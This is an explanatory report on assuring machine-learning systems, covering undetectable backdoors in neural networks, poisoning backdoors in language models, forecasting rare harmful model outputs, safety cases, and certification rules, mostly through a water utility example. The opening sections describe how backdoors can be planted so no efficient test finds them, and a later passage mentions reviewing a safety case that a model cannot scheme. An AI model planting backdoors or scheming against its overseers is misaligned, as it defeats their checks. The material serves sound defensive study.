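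If the customer can only submit inputs and see the outputs, the company can plant such a backdoor in any network, and no efficient test will find even one input on which the altered network differs from the original. This result assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

For some simple networks with one hidden layer, the backdoor is undetectable even to a customer who can examine every parameter and all the training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers used in it. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, including problems about high-dimensional lattices that also underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. A fast method for solving them would remove the guarantee.

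The theorem also limits robustness certificates. An honestly trained network might have no adversarial examples, while a backdoored version of it has one near every input. An efficient verifier that could prove the first network robust would distinguish it from the second, which the theorem rules out. So no efficient verifier can prove such an honestly trained network robust.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the key can produce stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. They extend the idea to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random compression of the input. Even unlimited computing power hardly helps to detect a backdoor in these networks, and it helps less the more the first layer compresses. Someone with the key can produce pairs of different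 inputs that the network treats as almost identical, which nobody can do efficiently without it.

These theorems don't cover every backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data is in a weaker position. If training on those examples teaches the network to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn to recognise it too. In tests on four language models, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked. But the defender first needs examples of the trigger, perhaps from the records of an earlier attack, so the result is little help to a utility that has never seen the yellow sticker in use.

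### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer can sometimes neutralize a backdoor in a neural network without first checking whether there is one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest a form of randomized smoothing, which works if the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor. But an attacker who knows the amount of noise can prepare a backdoor that needs a larger change.

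*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that avoids this weakness when the correct answers follow a simple rule. Suppose a network estimates the volume of water in a tank with vertical walls that holds 100 cubic metres per metre of depth, and a backdoor makes it output 200 at a depth of exactly 4.37 metres. To find the volume at that depth without querying the network there, the defender queries two random depths, such as 1.5 and 3 metres, gets 150 and 300, and extends the straight line to 4.37 metres, which gives 437. Repeating this with other pairs and taking the median removes the effect of an occasional wrong answer. The backdoor may still be in the network, but it no longer affects the result.

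The method needs no new training data for a straight-line rule, and the number of questions doesn't grow with the number of input variables. But extending the line magnifies small errors. With 100 variables, the basic version guarantees an error of at most 1 only if the network's own errors are almost always below 1/2,000. The defender also must know that the true relationship is close to a straight line, a polynomial or one of a few other simple forms. The link between a photograph of a gauge and the water level has no such known form, so the utility couldn't use the method on its camera.

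### Success rates and the number of attempts

A success rate means little without the number of attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For an attack that works 0.1% of the time, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
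| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The camera on the tank takes a picture every six minutes, so 1,000 attempts take just over four days. A test with 100 attempts would most likely have found nothing.

The formula doesn't hold if the attempts aren't independent. For example, an attack might work every time in a certain light, but only in that light, which occurs on one day in 1,000. A thousand attempts on the same day would then have only a 0.1% chance of any success. An attacker who learns from each failure may also need far fewer attempts than the formula gives. The tester also has to define success. A single misreading is harmless for the tank, so a successful attack would have to cause many in a row.

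### Forecasting rare failures

Users may send a language model billions of requests a day, more than developers can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues try to predict failures from a much smaller test. For each question, they estimate the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, even if it refuses almost every time. They then track how the highest of these probabilities rises as they ask more questions.

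Suppose the worst of 100 questions gets a harmful answer once in 10⁶ tries, and the worst of 1,000 once in 10⁴. Increasing the number of questions tenfold reduces the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If this pattern continues, the exponent falls to 2.67 for 10,000 questions and 1.78 for 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 questions would get a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time. The actual method transforms the ten highest probabilities so that this pattern becomes a straight line, then fits a line to them.

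The researchers tested the forecasts on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 questions to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The average error across all forecasts was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average, so a developer shouldn't rely on a single forecast.

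The method also assumes that later questions resemble the test questions and that the people asking them don't adapt. Like the 3/n rule for random tests, it predicts the results of many ordinary attempts but can't set a limit on what a skilled attacker could achieve.

*PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating examples of a failure for engineers to study, which a forecast doesn't provide. It measures how many model runs a method needs to get started, how realistic and varied its examples are, how often they show the behaviour, and how much compute each one takes. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which samples the model until the behaviour appears and then trains a copy on the results. If a behaviour appears once in a million answers, the baseline needs about a million answers to collect each example.

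### From a fooled camera to a crash

Many studies of physical attacks on vehicles count how often a sticker or poster fools the camera's network. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested representative attacks of this kind in a complete simulated driving system, where each decision affects what the camera records next. None caused a crash or a traffic violation. A car that misses a stop sign in most pictures may still detect it in time to brake. Redesigning the attack to account for the whole driving system made it much more effective, so the earlier failures don't show that such cars are safe.

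*ControlLoc* (2024) measured both stages for an attack on a car's system for tracking other vehicles. The researchers first recorded in the physical world how far the attack shifted the tracked position of another vehicle. They then fed those shifts into Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator, with 20 runs for each condition. The car crashed or made a needless emergency stop in 81.3% of runs, and never did so without the attack. The rate was 91.3% when the other vehicle seemed to move into the car's path and 71.3% when it seemed to move out of it. Counting crashes and needless stops together makes these rates hard to interpret, because a needless stop is usually much less serious than a collision.

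The choice of measure can also hide damage. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) defines the collision rate as the share of collisions among the scenes in which the car planned a route. Suppose an attack stops the car from planning a route in 40 of 100 scenes and causes a crash in 6 of the other 60. The collision rate is 10%, but the car drives safely in 54 of the 100 scenes. The paper therefore also reports the safe driving rate, which is calculated over all scenes.

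The utility could test its tank in the same way. It would photograph the gauge with various stickers on it, feed the pictures to the network in a simulation of the tank, and count how often the tank overflows or the town runs short of water. If the simulation includes the mechanical float, an attack that makes the network misread the gauge every time may still cause no overflow.

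## How is evidence combined into a case that a system is trustworthy?

Engineers combine proofs, test results and recovery times in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe or secure in a stated setting. The case links a claim to its evidence and lists the assumptions behind each step. The evidence usually makes the claim more likely without proving it. When the claim concerns safety, engineers call the document a safety case. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the idea to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

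### A case for a chlorine controller

Suppose the town's treatment plant uses a neural network to set the speed of its chlorine pump. The network's inputs are the water's flow, temperature and cloudiness, and a chlorine sensor's reading. The treated water spends 30 minutes in a holding tank before it flows to the town.

The claim is that during an attack no water with more than 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre reaches the town, and that normal dosing resumes within a day. The setting includes a threat model in which the attacker can send commands to the plant's computers and falsify the chlorine reading but can't enter the building.

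| Branch | Claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | False readings barely change the dose | A proof that sensor errors of up to 5% change the dose by at most 10% | The attacker can falsify the reading by more than 5% |
| Detection | An alarm sounds within ten minutes of an overdose | The detector caught 95% of the attacks in a recording | New attacks may look different, and the detector relies on the same chlorine sensor |
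| Safe fallback | A separate device caps the pump's speed | A proof about the device's program and a test on the real pump | The cap assumes normal flow. At half the flow, the same speed gives twice the concentration |
| Recovery | Staff restore normal dosing within a day | One drill, which took six hours | The backup may contain the attacker's changes |

The argument is the reasoning that connects these four claims to the main one. Small falsifications hardly change the dose. If a larger one makes the pump run too fast, the cap (a simple form of runtime assurance) limits the overdose. If the cap fails, the alarm still leaves operators 20 minutes to close the tank's outlet. Staff then restore the controller.

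Even if every step held, the claim would not rule out an attacker stopping the pump for 12 hours and sending the town undisinfected water.

### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

A defeater is a stated reason why part of the case might be wrong. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) classifies defeaters by what they attack:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. For example, another plant with the same controller has already sent out overdosed water.
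- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. Perhaps the staff in the recovery drill knew beforehand which computer had failed.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason why the conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence. During a large fire, the town may draw water so fast that it spends only eight minutes in the tank, so an alarm after ten minutes comes too late.

Undercutting defeaters are easy to miss because all the evidence can be correct.

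Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) centers on the search for defeaters. Each step of the argument can have a "sideclaim" that states the conditions under which the step is valid. In the chlorine case, one sideclaim would be that water always spends at least 30 minutes in the tank. Writing this down lets someone else check whether it holds for the flow during a fire.

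*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) considers a case incomplete until the team has either refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2026) allows a residual doubt only if its risk is small, and also considers how many there are. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking program might be tolerable when a hundred would not be.

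The finished case is meant to be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the verdict. This is a very demanding standard for security, since any newly discovered vulnerability could change the verdict. The plant would need a way to reopen the case after the controller goes into service.

The team should also record why it dismissed a defeater, as *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends, so that reviewers can check the reasoning. Hawkins's insulin pump example shows why this matters, perhaps unintentionally. The search for challenges reveals a missing hazard, allergic reactions to the pump's materials. But the developers dismiss the challenge that users might modify the pump, because they know of no credible way to do it and their tests show the pump is tamper-proof. Those reasons may be enough to rule out tampering by ordinary patients, but they are weak grounds for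 ruling out tampering by a skilled attacker.

### Assuring the neural network with AMLAS

Researchers at the University of York developed a method for building the part of the case that concerns a machine-learning component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) divides the work into six stages, which engineers carry out alongside development and repeat when a later stage exposes a problem. For the chlorine controller, they might look like this:

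1. **Scoping.** The engineers describe the network's role in the plant and decide which of the plant's safety requirements it has to meet.
2. **Safety requirements.** They turn these into requirements for performance and robustness, such as a dose within 0.2 milligrams per litre of the correct one, even in cloudy water.
3. **Data management.** They check that the data are accurate and cover the conditions the plant will meet, including spring floods and low flow at night.
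4. **Model learning.** They train the network and record why they chose its design and training method.
5. **Verification.** They test the network on data that played no part in its development, and prove what they can about it.
6. **Deployment.** They install the network, check that the real plant matches the earlier assumptions, and monitor the network's inputs and outputs.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the AMLAS process to a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians, and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains that AMLAS is for networks that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples before they go into service. A controller that keeps learning while it runs the pump would need additional arguments.

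AMLAS also takes the plant's safety requirements as its starting point. If the people who wrote them thought only about accidents, engineers could complete all six stages without considering an attacker. To consider one, the engineers would have to add their own questions, such as asking in stage 3 who could have altered the training data. If an outside company trains the network in stage 4, the tests in stage 5 may be unable to detect a backdoor.

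### Why two 90% defences may not stop 99% of attacks

Suppose the plant adds a valve that closes the tank's outlet when the water contains too much chlorine. The valve and the alarm each stop 90% of attacks. If their failures are independent, both fail in 10% × 10%, or 1%, of attacks. But if every attack that defeats one also defeats the other, both fail in 10%. We can't tell which is right from the two success rates alone.

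Now suppose that 5% of attacks falsify the chlorine sensor on which both defences rely. These attacks always defeat both, and the other failures are independent. The share of attacks that get through is then

5% + 95% × (5/95)² ≈ 5.3%

This is over five times the original estimate, and it still assumes that attackers choose their methods without regard to the defences. An attacker who knows about the shared sensor will falsify its readings in every attack, causing both defences to fail. A third defence that stopped only half of all attacks could still help a great deal if it had its own protected sensor.

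The same problem arises when engineers combine evidence. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program is correct and an analysis of its code gives 90%. Bloomfield and Rushby use different formulas for different relationships between two such figures:

| Relationship | Calculation | Combined confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Each independently removes doubts about the same claim | 1 − 0.05 × 0.10 | 99.5% |
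| One removes only doubts that the other also removes | The larger figure | 95% |
| The claim requires two independent things to be true | 0.95 × 0.90 | 85.5% |
| The claim requires both, and their relationship is unknown | 1 − (0.05 + 0.10) | 85% |

Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the result by their confidence that they have chosen the right relationship. If they are 90% confident that testing and code analysis are independent, 99.5% becomes about 89.5%. This is needlessly pessimistic, because it treats the evidence as worthless if independence fails, even though testing alone gave 95%. If the engineers rely on testing alone in that case, the result is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

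### A Bayesian calculation with a shared cause

A Bayesian belief network can represent a shared cause explicitly. The network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows showing which facts depend on which and probabilities for each combination.

Suppose the engineers use the same chemical model to train the chlorine controller and to judge whether its doses in tests are correct. They estimate that the model is right with a probability of 90%, and that a safe controller always passes the tests. Their other estimates depend on the model:

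| | Chemical model right | Chemical model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the controller is safe | 99% | 50% |
| Probability that an unsafe controller passes | 5% | 90% |

Before the tests, the probability that the controller is safe is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 94.1%. The probability that it is unsafe but passes anyway is

0.9 × 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 4.5%

If the controller passes, the probability that it is safe is 94.1/(94.1 + 4.5), or about 95.4%, so the tests have barely reduced the doubt. An engineer who assumed that only 5% of unsafe controllers ever pass would have calculated 99.7%. Almost all the remaining doubt concerns the chemical model, so the engineers would learn more by comparing the model with real water samples than by running more tests of the same kind.

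Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example, in which errors in a specification can affect both a program and the procedure that judges its test results. They calculate that 33% of incorrect programs would pass, or 13% if engineers first check that the specification is suitable for testing. However, these results require a faulty judging procedure to pass 86% of incorrect programs, while their table gives 30%. Using 30% would give about 14% and 8%. They acknowledge that they made up the probabilities and argue that the relationships matter more than the exact values.

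### The dispute over numerical confidence

Supporters of numerical estimates point out that words can mislead too. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, where decision-makers understood "fair chance" in different ways. But they also cite the space shuttle Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' concerns about seals in cold weather.

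Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 methods and found examples where nine of them gave implausible results. For the other three, they had no suitable worked example to adapt. One method scores how well the evidence supports a claim, from 0 to 1. They applied it to a system with 21 hazards:

| Situation | Score for the safety claim |
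|---|---|
| Good evidence for every hazard | 0.801 |
| Very poor evidence for one hazard | 0.765 |
| The same system and evidence, with 19 of the well-controlled hazards described as one | 0.079 |

The method accepts the system in the second situation and rejects it in the third, although only the description has changed. Another method gave 86% confidence that a system was safe when confidence that its hazard list was complete was only 0.1%. A third method could give very high confidence in a hazard list written by one incompetent engineer and checked by another, as long as someone had documented their independence and training.

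The inputs are uncertain as well. Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment in which 31 students judged arguments on a five-point scale. When students repeated a judgement, their answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1 point.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they calculate confidence only after the argument has passed a logical check and the team has dealt with every defeater. A hazard with very poor evidence would stop the process before then. They also multiply by confidence in the hazard list, so 0.1% confidence in the list would leave about 0.09% confidence in safety. (Their reply gives the original figure as 0.01%, which is a tenth of the one that Graydon and Holloway used.)

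This answers the examples but not the main objection, that nobody has shown that such methods give engineers trustworthy numbers. Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different analysts reach similar results, whether unimportant changes to the argument leave the result unchanged, and whether systems with low scores have more accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby offer worked calculations instead of such tests. But they recommend the numbers only as a supplement, mainly for comparing arguments and deciding where to focus effort, which is much safer than using them to decide whether to switch a plant on.

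Like average resilience scores, average confidence can mislead when an attacker chooses the target. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, three groups of hazards account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and confidence that each group is controlled is 90%, 95% and 80%, respectively. The weighted average is 90.5%, but an attacker can concentrate on the third group, where confidence is only 80%.

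A high confidence figure can also conceal most of the risk. Suppose the chlorine case concludes that a serious overdose has a one-in-a-million chance each year. The engineers are 95% confident in the case, and they put the chance at one in a hundred if the case is wrong. The overall chance is then

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

or about one in 2,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the case is wrong.

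### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case had taken nearly four years to produce and cost over £400,000, according to the official review, as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books).

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, later summarised the case's faults in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He says that 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, were not closed off or properly mitigated. The case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a compartment where fuel could meet hot pipes. The crews and engineers at the aircraft's base had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed.

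Many of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. A long record without a disaster is weak evidence about rare failures. The fleet's history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s was evidence against that assumption, but no one treated it as a defeater.

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias. As Hawkins summarises the objection, people who set out to show that a system is safe look for supporting evidence and tend to ignore the rest. Discussing critics such as Leveson, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the premise that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they accept that the risk of confirmation bias is a credible concern.

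Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", keeping them short, and giving the people who operate and maintain the equipment a major role in writing them. Hawkins wants authors to look for challenges after every step of the argument instead of leaving this to a final reviewer. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes how the software company goes further and asks the engineer writing the case to argue that the system is unsafe, so any bias towards the expected conclusion helps the search for faults.

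Independent challenge is another remedy, but the Nimrod already had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. Haddon-Cave complains that audits tended to check process rather than substance. At the chlorine plant, such an audit might confirm that the recovery drill took place but not check whether the backup was clean.

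### Do assurance cases find real faults?

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) provides some evidence that independent challenge can work. It examines Google DeepMind's argument that an AI model was incapable of scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The reviewers found important gaps, which they attribute to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind alone. But a gap in an argument isn't necessarily a fault in the system, so the chlorine plant could be safe despite its poor case. Nor does a finished case guarantee safety, since the Nimrod had one and was an unsafe aircraft.

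AI makes assurance cases much easier to write. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes methods that use language models, mostly from OpenAI's GPT series, to draft assurance cases or suggest defeaters (reasons to doubt a case's argument), and proposes using such models as reviewers too. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) addresses how to judge the defeaters a model suggests. This research concerns the quality of the arguments, so even good results would not show that the systems become safer.

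AI will probably be more useful for challenging a case than for drafting one. A fluent draft could repeat the problem with the Nimrod safety case with less effort, whereas a single good defeater can lead engineers to change the plant. The challenger should be a different AI model from the author, as in the SafeJIT project, because two copies of one model may fail together, as the valve and the alarm do when they share a sensor.

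The water utility could measure its reviewers' recall and precision by planting errors in a copy of the chlorine case, as in a search for software flaws. For instance, it could replace the real minimum time in the holding tank with a longer one. For the real case, it could count the defeaters that led engineers to change the plant, such as by making the pump's cap depend on the flow of water.

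## What do official certificates require, and what do they show?

An official certificate shows that a product, a development process or an organisation met a standard's requirements when someone examined it. Only some standards require anyone to attack the system.

A buyer needs to know whether a certificate covers a product, the maker's process, or the organization using the product. If the town's water utility is choosing a new PLC, a product certificate can show that the device is able to require a password. A process certificate can show that the maker reviews its code and repairs reported flaws. A certificate for the utility itself can show that it trains its staff and keeps an inventory. But a careful process can still produce a flawed PLC, and a utility can install a certified PLC without setting the password.

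### The four security levels of IEC 62443

IEC 62443 is the main family of security standards for operational technology. The IEC, the international standards body that publishes it, describes how an owner divides a plant into zones of equipment according to risk and sets a target security level for each zone and for the connections between zones. Each level is defined by the kind of attacker it is meant to protect against. The last column gives the examples in *IEC 62443 Standard*, a manual from the equipment maker Schneider Electric.

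| Level | Attacker's means | Resources | Skills | Motivation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unintentional | One person | None | None (mistakes) | Casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | Simple | Low | General | Low | Lone hacker, cybercriminal |
| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Industrial control | Moderate | Hacktivists, terrorists |
| 4 | Sophisticated, in a long campaign | Extended | Industrial control | High | Nation state |

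Each level adds required features. At level 1, a control system must authenticate the people who log in. Level 2 adds a separate identity for each person, level 3 adds a second proof of identity for logins from untrusted networks, and level 4 requires a second proof for every login. A level 3 product certificate therefore shows that the product has the level 3 features, but not that it has withstood an attack by a well-funded group or that the plant has switched the features on.

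The ISA Security Compliance Institute's *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024) recommends level 2 as the minimum because level 1 covers only coincidental or casual misuse. The institute benefits from demand for certificates because it runs a certification programme, ISASecure. However, the attacks of July 2026 support its argument, since they were deliberate but required little skill.

Attackers' skills, resources and motivation are supposed to rise together from one level to the next, but AI makes that less likely. A lone attacker with a language model may have the industrial knowledge of level 3 and the budget of level 2. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* raises a different objection, that levels based on attackers are hard to compare with a company's other risks. Many companies grade zones by the consequences of an attack instead. These grades should stay valid for longer,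 since an overflowing tank does the same damage whoever causes it, but an engineer can't tell from them how strong the defence has to be.

### Scoring an attack under the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. An independent laboratory examines the product, usually over several months, and a certification body issues the certificate. According to atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024), the evaluation must establish that the product's security controls are sufficient (they would counter the stated threats if they worked as claimed) and correct (they do work as claimed). The maker states the threats and assumptions, often from a standard template. One assumption may be, for example, that the device sits in a locked room.

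The laboratory also looks for attacks and scores each one using the method in Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). A higher score means a harder attack. A product resists "basic" attackers if every attack that works in its intended setting scores at least 10. The thresholds are 14 for "enhanced-basic" attackers, 20 for "moderate" and 25 for "high".

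Suppose an expert wants to replace the pump program in the tank's PLC. Over three months, the expert buys a PLC of the same type, reads out its firmware with specialised equipment, finds a flaw in the maintenance protocol and writes an attack program. The attack then needs only a brief connection to the real PLC. A second attacker, who is competent but not an expert, does the same in one week with an AI model.

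| Factor | Most points possible | Expert, three months | With AI, one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 19 | 10 | 1 |
| Expertise | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | 11 | 0 (public) | 0 (public) |
| Access | 10 | 1 (easy) | 1 (easy) |
| Equipment | 9 | 4 (specialised) | 4 (specialised) |
| **Total** | **57** | **21** | **9** |

If this is the easiest attack on the PLC, the PLC resists moderate attackers by the first score but fails even the lowest threshold by the second, although the device is the same. Small differences can change the result. If the second attacker needed two weeks, the total would be 10 and the PLC would barely pass at the lowest level.

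AI reduces the score so much here because time and expertise made up 16 of the original 21 points. It would reduce the score less for an attack that requires secret design documents, a long stay in a locked building or custom-made laboratory equipment. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, also counts the sample devices an attacker needs, which AI doesn't supply either.

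The score describes the first successful attack better than the ones that follow. Once the expert publishes the attack program, someone with no skill can use it in an afternoon with an ordinary laptop, and by the same table the attack scores 1. The smartcard version of the method separates the work of finding an attack from the work of repeating it. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, compares the two versions and warns that an attack scaling to many connected devices is catastrophic, and that evaluations barely consider attacks made of several parts. Both gaps matter for water utilities, since hundreds of them may use the same PLC and an attacker may reach it through a modem.

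Some schemes limit the laboratory's time instead. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) summarises a European standard, EN 17640, that sets out the skills evaluators need and the estimated work for each task, including penetration tests. France's CSPN certificate, an older scheme of this type, allows about 25 person-days, plus 10 for cryptography. The time limit makes certificates affordable for small makers, but a real attacker can spend longer than the evaluators did.

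The 2022 revision of the Common Criteria distinguishes attack-based from specification-based evaluation, as ISO/IEC (2022) explain in a guide to the changes. In a specification-based evaluation, the laboratory mainly runs tests that the specification prescribes. This makes two laboratories more likely to agree, but it also allows a maker to prepare for the tests.

### Vehicles and aircraft

UN Regulation 155 has applied to all new cars in the European Union since July 2024. A national authority or its appointed inspectors first examine how the manufacturer manages cybersecurity, from design until the cars leave the road, and issue a certificate that lasts up to three years. The manufacturer must then apply for approval of each type of vehicle, assess the risks, deal with a list of known threats, and test its defences. The authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle. After approval,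 the manufacturer must monitor attacks and report at least once a year.

The regulation therefore requires some evidence of performance, but it doesn't specify how skilled the testers must be or how long they must try. Most manufacturers organise the work using ISO/SAE 21434, which describes a process for finding threats, rating them and choosing defences, but prescribes no particular technology. One of its suggested ways to rate an attack uses the same five factors as the Common Criteria, so an AI model can invalidate a car maker's ratings in the same way as the ratings for the PLC.

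Aviation has rules for all three subjects of certification. For the product, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires large aeroplanes to be protected against unauthorised electronic interference that could endanger them. For the process, DO-326A (ED-202A in Europe) describes how to assess security risks during development and present the results to the authority. For the organisation, the EU's Part-IS rules require airlines, manufacturers and others to manage information security.

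DO-326A is a process standard, but its companion, DO-356A, includes "refutation", in which testers try to show that a defence fails. SYSGO's *Why is Common Criteria security certification useful* counts 32 requirements on which DO-356A and the Common Criteria fully or mostly agree. SYSGO, which sells operating systems, argues that makers can reuse evidence from one certificate for another. That can save a lot of work if the assumptions behind the first certificate also hold for the second. An operating system evaluated for a locked server room may face different attackers in an aircraft cabin.

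In 2024, EASA published guidance on machine learning systems that assist a pilot or share tasks with one. EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a neural network will operate, check that the data cover them, and provide evidence that the network performs well on new data and stays stable when its inputs change. A robustness certificate could supply part of this evidence, but only for the input changes it covers. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

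### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network. It leaves out cars and certified aircraft products, which have their own rules. The table lists its main dates and those of the AI Act after a postponement in July 2026.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: rules for the bodies that examine products |
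| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: reporting by manufacturers |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk duties for listed uses, including safety components in water and electricity supply |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: all remaining duties |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

Only the first two sets of rules apply in December 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a more detailed report within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. Severe incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour report. The manufacturer must also inform the affected users. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that these duties began on schedule.

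The reporting duty also covers old products. If the town is in the EU and its PLC dates from 2015, the maker must report an exploited flaw even though it no longer supports the device, according to July 2026 guidance described in Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. But the act doesn't require the maker to look for flaws in old products, or to fix them unless it substantially modifies the product after December 2027, so the utility might receive a warning but no update. The parts of the act that apply early also don't include the article on fines, which can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

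From December 2027, new products must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities, be secure by default, control access, and protect commands and programs from unauthorised changes. They must also protect essential functions after an incident. Manufacturers must test security regularly, repair vulnerabilities without delay and normally support a product for at least five years. A manufacturer that avoided finding flaws so that none were "known" would break the duty to test, but the act doesn't say how much testing is enough.

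The manufacturer also writes the risk assessment that determines which requirements apply and how, so it effectively chooses the threat model. For most products, it can then declare conformity itself. Stricter procedures apply to listed categories such as routers, modems, firewalls and smartcards. PLCs aren't on the list, so the modem beside the tank may need an outside examination even though an ordinary PLC running the pump doesn't.

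When an outside body does examine a product, it studies the documents, inspects samples and runs tests. It can publish its report only if the manufacturer agrees, so a buyer may see the certificate without learning how hard anyone tried to break the product.

Technical standards are supposed to turn general requirements into specific ones. The European Commission asked for 41 of them, with deadlines from August 2026 to October 2027. Even if the last ones arrive on time, manufacturers will have only about six weeks to apply them before the rules take effect.

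### Robustness duties in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup systems. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures against poisoned training data, tampered models and adversarial examples. Article 15 is unusual in naming these attacks, but it doesn't specify a minimum robust accuracy, how large an input change to test, or how many attempts a test should include.

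These duties don't yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by 16 months for listed uses and by a year for regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. Until those standards exist, a developer can't be sure what "appropriate" means for a network that reads a water gauge.

The regulation also narrows which systems count as safety components. An AI system has a safety function only if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A network that only schedules the pump to run when electricity is cheap has no such function. However, a component also qualifies if its failure would endanger people or property, so a network that doses chlorine probably qualifies.

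Systems already on the market are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers whole models, so a maker that sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 regardless. For other systems, the exemption gives makers a reason to leave an old design unchanged, even where a redesign would make it more robust.

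A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if the manufacturer's declaration demonstrates the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act. The system must still meet the AI Act's separate requirements for accuracy and robustness. For machinery, aircraft and vehicles, the AI Act's requirements will mostly take effect through each sector's own rules.

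### Which schemes require evidence of performance?

The schemes differ most in how they choose the attacker and whether anyone has to play that role:

| Scheme | What is covered | Examiner | Attacker | Lasts | Tests by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443 product certificate | Product features and maker's process | Certification body | Four levels | Varies | Mainly scans for known flaws |
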